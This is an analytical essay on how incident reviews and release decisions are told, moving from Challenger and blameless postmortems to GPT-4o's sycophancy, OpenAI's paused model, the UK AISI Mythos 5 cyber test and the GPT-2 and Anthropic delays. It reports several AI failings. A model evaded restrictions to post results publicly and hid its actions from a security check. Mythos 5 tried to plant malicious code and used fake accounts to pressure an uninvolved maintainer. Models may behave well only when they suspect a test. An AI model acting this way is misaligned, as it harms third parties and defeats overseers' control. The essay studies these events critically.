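Every reviewer has to decide where the story begins. A review of *Challenger* that starts on the evening before the launch is about managers who overruled engineers, and the natural lesson is to listen to engineers. If the review starts when NASA first accepted eroded O-rings, the engineers share the responsibility, and the lesson is to ask where the current standard came from.

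The causes a reviewer finds depend partly on the reviewer's method. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared eight accident investigation manuals. Each was based on a model of how accidents happen, and the causes that investigators find reflect that model. An investigator whose manual covers operators, equipment and procedures will probably report little about budgets. The reported causes then become the list of things to fix, so problems the manual omits can go unfixed. After *Challenger*, NASA mostly fixed what the Commission had identified.

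Reviewers also assign or withhold blame, and they usually finish with a lesson. The lesson is the part most likely to become a precedent, because it is a short instruction. It is also the part that the evidence constrains least. Engineers can test whether a seal fails in the cold, but not how much doubt should stop the next launch.

Readers can easily miss these choices because an official report seems simply to state what happened. *Authoritative Sensemaking in a Public Inquiry Report* (2004), by the organizational researcher Andrew Brown, examines how one such report acquired its authority. The report came from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform in 1988. Brown, who later studied an official report on the collapse of Barings Bank, argued that inquiry reports take the politics out of a disaster and reassure the public that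 institutions can keep such dangers under control. Reports can do this and still have correct findings. The British government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, and operators have since had to make a formal case that their platforms are safe. But readers can learn little about the strength of a report's evidence from its confident tone.

### Reviews without blame

Many software companies hold a *blameless* review after an online service breaks down. John Allspaw described the practice at Etsy, an online marketplace, in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers explain in detail what they did, what they expected to happen and what they knew at the time. The company promises not to punish them for it, in order to learn facts that people would hide if they were afraid. Edmondson concluded that many failures go unreported, which suggests that a company can lose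 many of these facts without that promise. Asking what people knew at the time may also reduce hindsight bias a little.

If reviewers assume that everyone acted reasonably, they may never ask whether someone with authority accepted a danger that others had pointed out, and their account can leave that decision out. The *Columbia* board similarly complained about launch reviews that everyone signed and for which no one was accountable.

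Protecting an engineer who typed the wrong command is also different from protecting an executive who overruled a warning. People mostly learn about the system from the engineer's mistake, but a later manager may cite or imitate the executive's choice. A review can state which role made the decision and what objections that person heard without recommending punishment.

### The update that flattered users

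On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to training that relied too much on short-term user feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called this explanation "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's fuller review of 2 May to "a good outage postmortem".

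The fuller review, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also began by discussing training. Developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

More unusually, OpenAI described what its staff had known before the launch. They had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the pre-release checks tested for it. The update did well on the existing tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched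 the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

This admission recasts a training mistake as a decision, which can serve as a precedent. It is also against OpenAI's interest, which makes it more credible than a defense would have been. But OpenAI does not say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts, or how strongly they expressed them. Hindsight could make vague unease look like a clearer warning than it was.

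A reader would also need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious behavior problem, and testers express doubts about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. The chance that an update they doubt is bad is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

If testers instead have doubts about half of the good updates, the chance falls to about 8%. Even 8% might justify a week's delay, because waiting does little harm and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. But without a record of the testers' earlier doubts, nobody can tell whether they were perceptive or just often uneasy.

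OpenAI drew a cautious lesson. It had used its tests for problems such as deception and hallucination (confidently stating things that are false) more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence came from impressions and the numbers looked good. This moves part of the burden of proof back to the people who want to launch. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update first.

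The episode also complicates the case for relying on precedent for small, reversible updates. OpenAI had expected this one to be fairly subtle, and although it could restore the old model within a day, it could not undo the conversations people had already had. It concluded, among other things, that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

### What would have counted against iterative deployment?

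OpenAI's July 2026 account of its paused model describes a system that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, the model persisted in ways that earlier models had not. OpenAI told it to post the results of one task only to an internal chat channel, but it got around its restrictions and published them on a public website. In another case, it concealed what it was doing from a security check.

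During the pause, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. Staff then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It therefore restored limited access, and it took the episode as support for iterative deployment.

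A finding supports a policy only if it is more likely when the policy is good than when it is bad. In the language of probability,

odds that the policy is good, after the finding = odds before × P(finding if good) / P(finding if bad)

A finding should change nobody's mind about whether a decision was wise if it was about equally likely either way. A new kind of model would probably show some unexpected failures under limited use whether or not starting that use was wise. If no failures had appeared, a company could have cited that as a success for iterative deployment too. The results test the policy only if some possible result would count against it.

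OpenAI's account suggests several such results, including that a longer test before the limited use could have exposed the same failures. The unauthorized posting occurred during an internal evaluation, while the model was working on a public benchmark, so at least one of the failures could be found without ordinary use. OpenAI could answer that it did not know to look for such behavior until it happened, and that its earlier models had given up instead.

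Another would be that people noticed too late. OpenAI gives no dates for the pause and does not report how long the model had misbehaved before anyone intervened. A third would be harm that a pause could not reverse. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. The method was a faster way to train a small language model, so its spread did little damage, but closing the post would have come just as late if the model had published something dangerous.

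OpenAI also published no pass mark for restoring access. If it had stated beforehand that the monitor must catch, say, 95% of the replayed bad actions, readers could have seen whether the monitor met that mark. "Considerably more" could describe a large improvement on a poor start.

The account is good evidence for a narrower claim, that a fixed set of tests cannot anticipate everything a model will do. But someone who accepts this could still want harder tests, a smaller first group of users, or more monitoring from the start. The lesson OpenAI drew already includes monitoring and the ability to pause, so the disagreement is mainly about how much evidence OpenAI should have before limited use begins.

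OpenAI's emphasis soon shifted. On 21 July, the day after the account appeared, it made a security disclosure. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, from iTnews, reports that the UK's AI testers later compared this disclosure to an incident of their own. OpenAI later announced that it had slowed its work on larger models, partly by pausing one kind of training for two weeks. *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, from Constellation Research, quotes the company's reason that standards of monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead of those risks". A manager who remembered that statement would have a better precedent for waiting than one who remembered only the July account.

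### Two accounts of one test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 it set several models a cybersecurity challenge to find protected data in a simulated network. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve the code. The attempt failed. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of what the model had done.

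UK AISI and Anthropic agree on the main facts, including that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their usual cyber safeguards. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The two organizations' figures differ only because they count different runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, identified unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5 alone, which is nine of 43. Someone retelling the incident could truthfully put the rate at 8% of all runs or 21% of Mythos 5's, and Anthropic used the second figure, which is worse for its own model.

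AISI's own two reports illustrate Lundberg and colleagues' point about method. In August, AISI examined the whole test and found open internet access, no live monitoring, and, in some runs, faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules. It also admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The October report covers only *alignment*, or whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend, so the main causes it identifies are in the model. Readers of the August report will therefore want better network controls and readers of the October report will want better training, although AISI wants both.

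For the October report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested why the model had treated a real person as part of the exercise. They simulated the situation using a summary of the model's earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it keep working, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued the attack in three of 25 samples.

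The software had condensed an account of past work into a summary so that the model could keep going. The original summary called the maintainer a "persona", which was wrong about the most important fact. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones before running their experiments, but the attacks continued, so the misleading summary cannot have been the only cause. They think Mythos 5 was using a form of motivated reasoning, because its bad arguments always favored the conclusion that let it finish the task.

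Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It also judged that this case departed somewhat less from the assigned task than another Mythos 5 incident, because the model had tried permitted methods first. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had stressed the test conditions, in which the model was deliberately run without safeguards and given internet access. AISI acknowledged those conditions too, but added that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. The experiments of Tinsley and colleagues suggest that AISI's description of a narrow escape is more likely to make readers take precautions.

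In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% of runs, Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and its Opus 5.5 in none. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized a test. The newer Anthropic models mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in their written reasoning much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples.

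Each explanation would set a different precedent. A low score on the next model is good evidence that it is safe to release if training solved the problem, but weak evidence about ordinary use if the newer models behave well mainly when they suspect a test. In the second case, a company that relied on the score could accept more risk without knowing it. Anthropic's suggestion could be right, since it has information about training that AISI lacks, but it also has the stronger reason to hope so. AISI has an interest too, because its test setup looks less careless if the model was unusually badly behaved.

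Having reports from both AISI and Anthropic is better than having one, since the two organizations have different interests, but the reports are not fully independent. The organizations worked from the same transcripts and shared and discussed their findings. Their agreement is strong evidence about what the model did, but weaker evidence that they considered every cause. AISI has arranged to share the transcripts with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

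### Why publish at all?

OpenAI also publishes shorter reports of misbehavior by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. By September 2026 it had issued three incident notices and nine other reports, according to Järviniemi and colleagues' reference list. The three notices came out between 26 August and 11 September, and the first concerned Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers can look for recurring failures across a series of reports, which they can't do with a single dramatic case. But they can't calculate how often things go wrong without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, and OpenAI chooses which cases to include.

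Outsiders may wait months for any account of an incident. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the transcripts only in August, while gathering files for METR. The company published the assessment on 9 September. Most of the delay was in discovering the problem, but a company can also be slow to report one. A useful review needs to give the dates of both discovery and publication, because slow discovery calls for better monitoring and slow reporting calls for firmer duties to disclose.

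The number of incidents a company publishes also depends on how hard it looks, so a company that never searched might look safer. On 30 July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during tests. That scan had missed the transcripts of the January case, so anyone who retold the July account would have repeated an honest mistake. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. iTnews reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 old transcripts after its own incident.

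There are good reasons not to treat every disclosure as a mark against the company that makes it. OpenAI and AISI both say they publish so that others can learn, which is reasonable. Serious incidents are rare enough that each organization sees only a few, and outsiders often have no other source. Publication also puts commitments on record with a date. OpenAI has promised to block launches over bad behavior, and employees, journalists and regulators can now quote that promise back to it. If readers punished candor more than silence, companies would have less reason to publish, and the stories told inside them would be even harder to check.

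Outside reviewers can make a company's account more trustworthy, depending on their terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future, which would help, because the public never sees vetoed reviews and so cannot tell whether the published ones are typical.

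## How has OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 been retold?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it explained why it was holding the model back, and it published three more updates before the end of 2019, so anyone can compare later accounts with what the company wrote at the time. Most of those accounts, including some by people who defend the decision, leave out something important.

### What OpenAI did in 2019

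GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent text, though not reliably. OpenAI thought that about half of the model's samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

On 14 February, OpenAI announced that it would not release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or the data and code used to train it. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. The same day, it released a much smaller version for researchers to experiment with.

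OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped only to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It promised to discuss its strategy again in six months but did not promise to release a larger model.

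Three months later, in May, OpenAI adopted a plan to release GPT-2 in steps, which it called staged release. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. The full model came out on 5 November, according to Synced (2019).

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's main reasons for releasing it |
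|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a less capable model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already build something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | No attempts at misuse found, and several beneficial uses |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Only slightly more convincing than the previous size, no strong evidence of misuse, and a chance to complete a test of staged release |

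OpenAI and its partners used the time between releases to test some of their fears. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell study judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had helped select the GPT-2 text, as a propagandist might. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute then trained the model further on extremist material and showed that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

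There was good evidence that people could misuse GPT-2, but by November OpenAI had found no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases of it. It had only seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing. A longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), attributed this discussion to media attention and acknowledged the limits of OpenAI's monitoring.

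The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. OpenAI admitted it could not be aware of all threats, and until November it had published only the smaller versions, so its findings are mostly about a cautious release.

OpenAI also wanted the decision to become a precedent. In August, its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" if it succeeded in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI that can do any task a person can. Such examples might not exist, so OpenAI was creating its own. By November, other organizations had released larger language models, which weakened the case for continuing to withhold GPT-2, but OpenAI had kept to its plan so that later developers would have a complete test case to study.

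### What critics said at the time

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Packt Hub collected similar complaints from Twitter. Mark Riedl wrote that withholding the model exaggerated its importance while preventing anyone from replicating the work, and Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear.

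Others were more impressed. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching an earlier dialogue system's output for a single plausible sentence in late 2016, and described being "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. The online magazine The Gradient published both an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that the decision to withhold it was justified.

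By August, some critics questioned whether holding GPT-2 back could achieve anything. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was not very useful for work that others could replicate so easily, but might set a useful precedent.

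Cohen and Huyen made these objections before anyone knew how the full release would turn out, so they were not relying on hindsight. Their objections also do not depend on GPT-2 being harmless, because OpenAI would have gained little by waiting if others could soon build the same model.

### How an experiment became "too dangerous"

The word "dangerous" does not appear in OpenAI's February announcement, yet by November The Verge had attributed that judgment to the company in the headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). The article itself was more careful, explaining that OpenAI had held the model back because it feared people would use it to spread disinformation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a similar headline, about an AI "too dangerous to release to the public", "overwrought".

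The short version is partly true, since OpenAI did withhold the full model because it feared harm. But "too dangerous to release" presents a worry about what some people might do as a property of the model, and leaves out OpenAI's doubts and its promise to reconsider. If OpenAI was running an experiment in steps, publishing the full model in November completed it, but to readers who think OpenAI had declared the model too dangerous, publishing it nine months later looks like an admission of error or proof that the warning was a stunt.

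Specialists remembered the episode differently. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses GPT-2 to illustrate staged release, which it defines as releasing a system gradually "over a predetermined amount of time". It correctly reports that OpenAI released four sizes over nine months, but OpenAI had not announced those stages in February, so this account makes the process look more planned than it was. It also describes a staged release that went wrong. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

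Clark, who had helped make the decision to hold back GPT-2 and had since moved to Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024. In passages quoted by Willison, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policies, because it is hard to know when those risks will materialize, on what scale and how severely. He also cautioned that governments seldom give power back. Although he had come to doubt the forecasts behind the decision, he still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the effects and progress of AI.

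### OpenAI's new explanation

In March 2025, OpenAI attributed the GPT-2 decision to a view of AGI it no longer held. Under that view, AGI would arrive in one sudden jump, so companies could prepare only by practicing on existing systems and treating them more cautiously than their apparent power required. OpenAI wrote that it had come to see AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so a company could learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one.

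This explanation ties the GPT-2 decision to a theory that OpenAI no longer holds. Someone who cites the decision as a reason to withhold another model can then seem to rely on that theory, even if the new worry is ordinary misuse.

Brundage rejected the explanation in posts quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He denied that any part of the GPT-2 release depended on expecting a sudden jump. He argued that the release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. As an author of the February announcement and the first author listed on the May update, he was well placed to know, but he was also defending his own work.

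Documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage on why OpenAI held back GPT-2. In February, OpenAI wrote about spam and fake news, not AGI. It also expected its security concerns to "grow over time", which fits gradual progress better than a sudden jump. But Clark's remark to MIT Technology Review shows that practicing for AGI was part of the purpose, so OpenAI's 2025 account has some basis. Its weak point is the link to a sudden jump, because practice would also be useful if AGI arrived gradually.

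Brundage is right that OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments, but his account makes the first step sound like part of a plan that OpenAI only announced in May 2019. Staged release also meant publishing the weights of smaller versions of a model OpenAI had already built in full, whereas today OpenAI mostly keeps the weights and sells access. Both approaches hold that a company should learn from one release before making the next.

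News coverage would have made it hard for readers to judge Brundage's claim that the release was incremental. TechCrunch and Nolan both quoted the claim but left out half of the increments. Both wrote that OpenAI had given selected news outlets access to a demonstration instead of releasing GPT-2, and neither mentioned the small model that OpenAI published the same day. TechCrunch then dated the first partial release to six months after the announcement, by which time OpenAI had already released two versions.

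Brundage's concern about the burden of proof is more speculative. He wrote that it "feels as if" OpenAI was setting one up, and he praised most of the document. In it, OpenAI also commits to working on safeguards before risks have fully developed, which does not require overwhelming evidence of danger. Still, an example can influence people more than a general commitment, and the document presents its only example of withholding a model as excessive caution.

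Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering possible justifications for future actions that might not fit its past safety standards. He also thought iterative deployment worked best with frequent releases and small changes, and was not convinced that the changes in OpenAI's next systems would be small.

### Was the caution a mistake?

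Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, used the same episode to argue that companies should be ready to stop. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he pointed out that critics had wanted the full model immediately, when nobody understood what it would do. He accepted that it turned out to do no harm, but wrote that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. Brundage similarly thought that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but that this did not make it responsible given what people knew in 2019.

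This is the usual objection to outcome bias. Mowshowitz also argued that if AI is improving exponentially, companies that react only to effects they can already see will react too late. On this view, a company that never stops too early will probably stop too late at some point. He supported iterative deployment for current models, with precautions, but only if companies use it partly to find out when to stop.

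He was wrong, however, to write that OpenAI had tested GPT-2 while still being able to turn it off, which he described as the point. OpenAI could have cancelled the next release, but it could not turn off the versions it had already published. This matters under his own distinction between open and closed deployment, because a company can be bolder with a model it can withdraw.

There is also a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. A harmless result is some evidence that the original fears were too great, and a company that never lowered its fears would be ignoring what it had learned. Waiting also has drawbacks, such as slower research on detecting machine-written text. Limited use can reveal problems that tests miss, as OpenAI found with the long-running model whose pause it reported in July 2026.

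A simple inequality helps separate the parts of the argument that depend on hindsight from those that don't. Holding a model back for a while is worthwhile if

*p* × *f* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of serious misuse, *H* is the harm it would do, *f* is the fraction of that harm that waiting would prevent, and *C* is the cost of waiting. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a harm 100 times as large as the cost of waiting. Then waiting is worthwhile if it would prevent more than a fifth of the harm, because 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1.

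The later absence of misuse suggests that *p* or *H* was lower than OpenAI feared, but it provides little evidence about *f*, the subject of Huyen's objection. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which suggests that *f* was small. But Hugging Face also decided not to release a large version of its conversational system, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of Grover, their text generator, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its model. OpenAI's example may have persuaded some of them, in which case waiting prevented more access than its critics expected.

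A critic could therefore accept Mowshowitz's whole argument about hindsight and still think OpenAI was too cautious, because waiting did too little good. That objection would support checking whether others can replicate the next model, rather than assuming that the next warning is exaggerated. OpenAI's 2025 account does not mention replication, so readers cannot learn this more useful lesson from it.

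### Did OpenAI change its wording?

OpenAI may have softened its account within days of publishing it. Mowshowitz quotes it as describing caution "disproportionate to their apparent power", but OpenAI's page now reads "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". He also quotes it as saying OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2, which is now "initially didn't release". The current page also presents the caution as a source of safety lessons, which the sentence he quotes does not.

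Brundage's posts are some evidence of an early edit, because he too put "disproportionate" in quotation marks. TechCrunch reported that he criticized the document on the Wednesday of the week OpenAI published it. By Friday, 7 March 2025, Nolan was quoting "outsized caution", as do TechCrunch and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If OpenAI did edit the page, it probably did so that week.

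These quotations don't prove that the public page changed. Mowshowitz could have worked from an advance copy, and Brundage could have taken the word from him. An archived copy from the first days of March with the earlier wording would prove the change, and a series of copies could narrow down when it happened. OpenAI's page does not mention a revision.

"Disproportionate" implies that the caution was wrong when OpenAI chose it, whereas "outsized" could just mean unusually large. "Initially" also acknowledges that OpenAI released the model later. If OpenAI edited the wording, perhaps in response to criticism, it brought the account closer to the record of 2019. But if it didn't disclose the edit, someone who reads Brundage's objection to "disproportionate" caution and then checks the page could wrongly conclude that he had misquoted the company.

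### The story returns with Claude Mythos

In 2026, after Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release, people used the GPT-2 story to dismiss the company's warnings. In the short version of that story, OpenAI called a text generator too dangerous to release, then released it anyway, and nothing happened. The comparison was especially tempting because the same people seemed to be raising the same alarm. Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei had all put their names to the GPT-2 announcement before helping to found Anthropic.

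A past false alarm cannot settle whether a new warning is true. Even if the two cases were comparable, Laplace's rule would give the second warning a one in three chance of being right after one false alarm, which would be far too high to ignore for a serious danger. It is still reasonable to suspect, as critics did in 2019, that a company benefits from describing its product as dangerously powerful.

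The cases also differ in what the models could do. GPT-2 could only produce text for someone else to misuse, and much of it was poor. Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project during UK AISI's test. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it warned that misuse would become more likely if text generators became "more reliable and coherent". People who cite the harmless release as a reason to ignore later warnings leave out that condition.

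## How has Anthropic told the story of the models it held back?

Anthropic's leaders are proud of the company's two delays, whereas OpenAI came to describe its own best-known delay as excessive caution. In 2022 Anthropic kept an early version of its Claude chatbot private, and in 2026 it kept its Mythos models from the general public for about four months. The main dates of both delays are fairly well established, but the reasons for the first and the benefits of either are harder to check.

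### The chatbot before ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people. It had a chatbot more powerful than anything its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen, and he decided not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, on 30 November. Anthropic formally introduced Claude in March 2023.

Amodei has told this story at least twice in interviews. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* (TIME, 2024) reported the first. NDTV quoted the second from a podcast Amodei recorded with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath in February 2026.

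| | TIME, 2024 | Podcast, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More safety work | Anthropic continued testing Claude internally | Anthropic wanted "enough time to build these systems safely" |
| Fear of a race | Yes | Yes, an "arms race" |
| Commercial cost | Probably billions of dollars, in Perrigo's estimate | Probably the lead in consumer AI |
| Benefit | None claimed, and a race began anyway | "Probably the world gained a few months" |
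| Amodei's confidence | "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but "not totally clear-cut" | No doubts in the passages NDTV quotes |

Both versions mention the fear of a race, but the later one describes the safety work more vaguely. In the 2024 version, Anthropic was testing a particular model, while in the 2026 version it was gaining time to build such systems safely. The later version also omits Amodei's doubt and adds a benefit, although nothing obvious happened between the interviews to show how much later the race would otherwise have started. Some of these differences may be due to editing, since part of the TIME version is in Perrigo's words and NDTV quotes only excerpts.

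A third version, which appeared when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, focuses on other companies' testing rather than Anthropic's. In *Anthropic*, Singh describes employees discussing on Slack whether to release Claude and worrying about how little time other labs would spend testing their own chatbots once the first one was out.

Amodei told Kamath that the decision was "public" and "well documented". The public documents from before ChatGPT mostly support the less controversial half of the story, that Anthropic had a chat assistant. Its researchers published a paper about training one in April 2022. *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023, contains its best-known early explanation for keeping Claude private. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing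 it, and that it had started to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

This essay was also written after the events, but only by months, and it fits the interviews reasonably well. It supports the claim that Anthropic chose deliberately and was thinking about what competitors had already released. It differs slightly on safety, because using a model for research is not the same as testing whether it is fit to release. The Slack messages that Singh mentions would be better evidence than any interview, if Anthropic kept them.

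### Did waiting slow anyone down?

Waiting could have delayed the race by little more than Amodei's "few months". ChatGPT set off the race about three months after the decision to wait, so Claude could have set it off about three months sooner, or somewhat more if it was ready in the spring. This assumes Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. If the chance of that was 50%, and a quieter launch would not have started the race any sooner, the expected delay was about six weeks. Neither Perrigo nor NDTV discusses whether a company of 50 people could have served an audience of ChatGPT's size.

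On AI risk forums, some commenters doubt that Anthropic's restraint slowed anyone, guessing that OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT at about the same time anyway. Even if they are right, that would not refute Amodei, who claims that releasing Claude would have started the race sooner, not that keeping it private delayed ChatGPT.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic's model may have led OpenAI to move faster even though it wasn't released. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumors of a chatbot at Anthropic had circulated inside OpenAI shortly before its leaders decided to launch ChatGPT. If those rumors influenced the decision, a company can intensify a race just by building something its competitors hear about.

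The 2022 story also includes a condition for release. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic could release its own chatbot once another company had released one and the arms race had started. Someone at Anthropic could therefore cite the 2022 decision as a reason to hold back a dangerous model, or as a reason to release it as soon as a competitor releases one like it.

### A promise that nobody wrote down

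In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as, by some measures, the most capable publicly available AI system at the time. People who follow the company argued about whether this broke a promise. Some remember its leaders saying that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Others remember no such commitment, and no public text settles the matter.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It gave no rule about which models it would train or release, though a reader could easily take these statements as a promise to stay behind the leaders.

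Everyone in the dispute may be sincere. A founder who said in 2022 that the company did not want to push the frontier could have been describing its current plan, while the listener heard a permanent promise. Not pushing the frontier could also mean not training the world's strongest model, not releasing it, or not releasing it with so large a lead that competitors would speed up. Claude 3 could break the second of these promises without breaking the third. In Fischhoff and Beyth's study of President Nixon's trips, students misremembered their own numerical forecasts within six months, so memories of a conversation from years earlier are weak evidence of its exact wording.

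If there was a commitment, it did almost nothing to restrain Anthropic because it was unwritten. Nobody could say when Anthropic broke it, so the company never had to announce or defend a change of policy. Outsiders could not tell whether its leaders had abandoned a promise, changed a plan or done what they had always intended.

In a post reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had for years followed a strategy he called the "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so puts pressure on others to do the same. He added that the strategy worked much better if the company was at the frontier, which was "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". He was already talking about a race to the top in Perrigo's 2024 article, so he did not invent the idea to answer his critics in 2026. But his earlier use of the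 phrase does not show how close to the frontier Anthropic first meant to be, and he may have learned the lesson about being there only after the original plan was made.

### The Mythos delay

The Mythos delay is better documented because Anthropic explained it at the time. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a program that gave organizations responsible for important software access to the model. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed a head start. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards against misuse.

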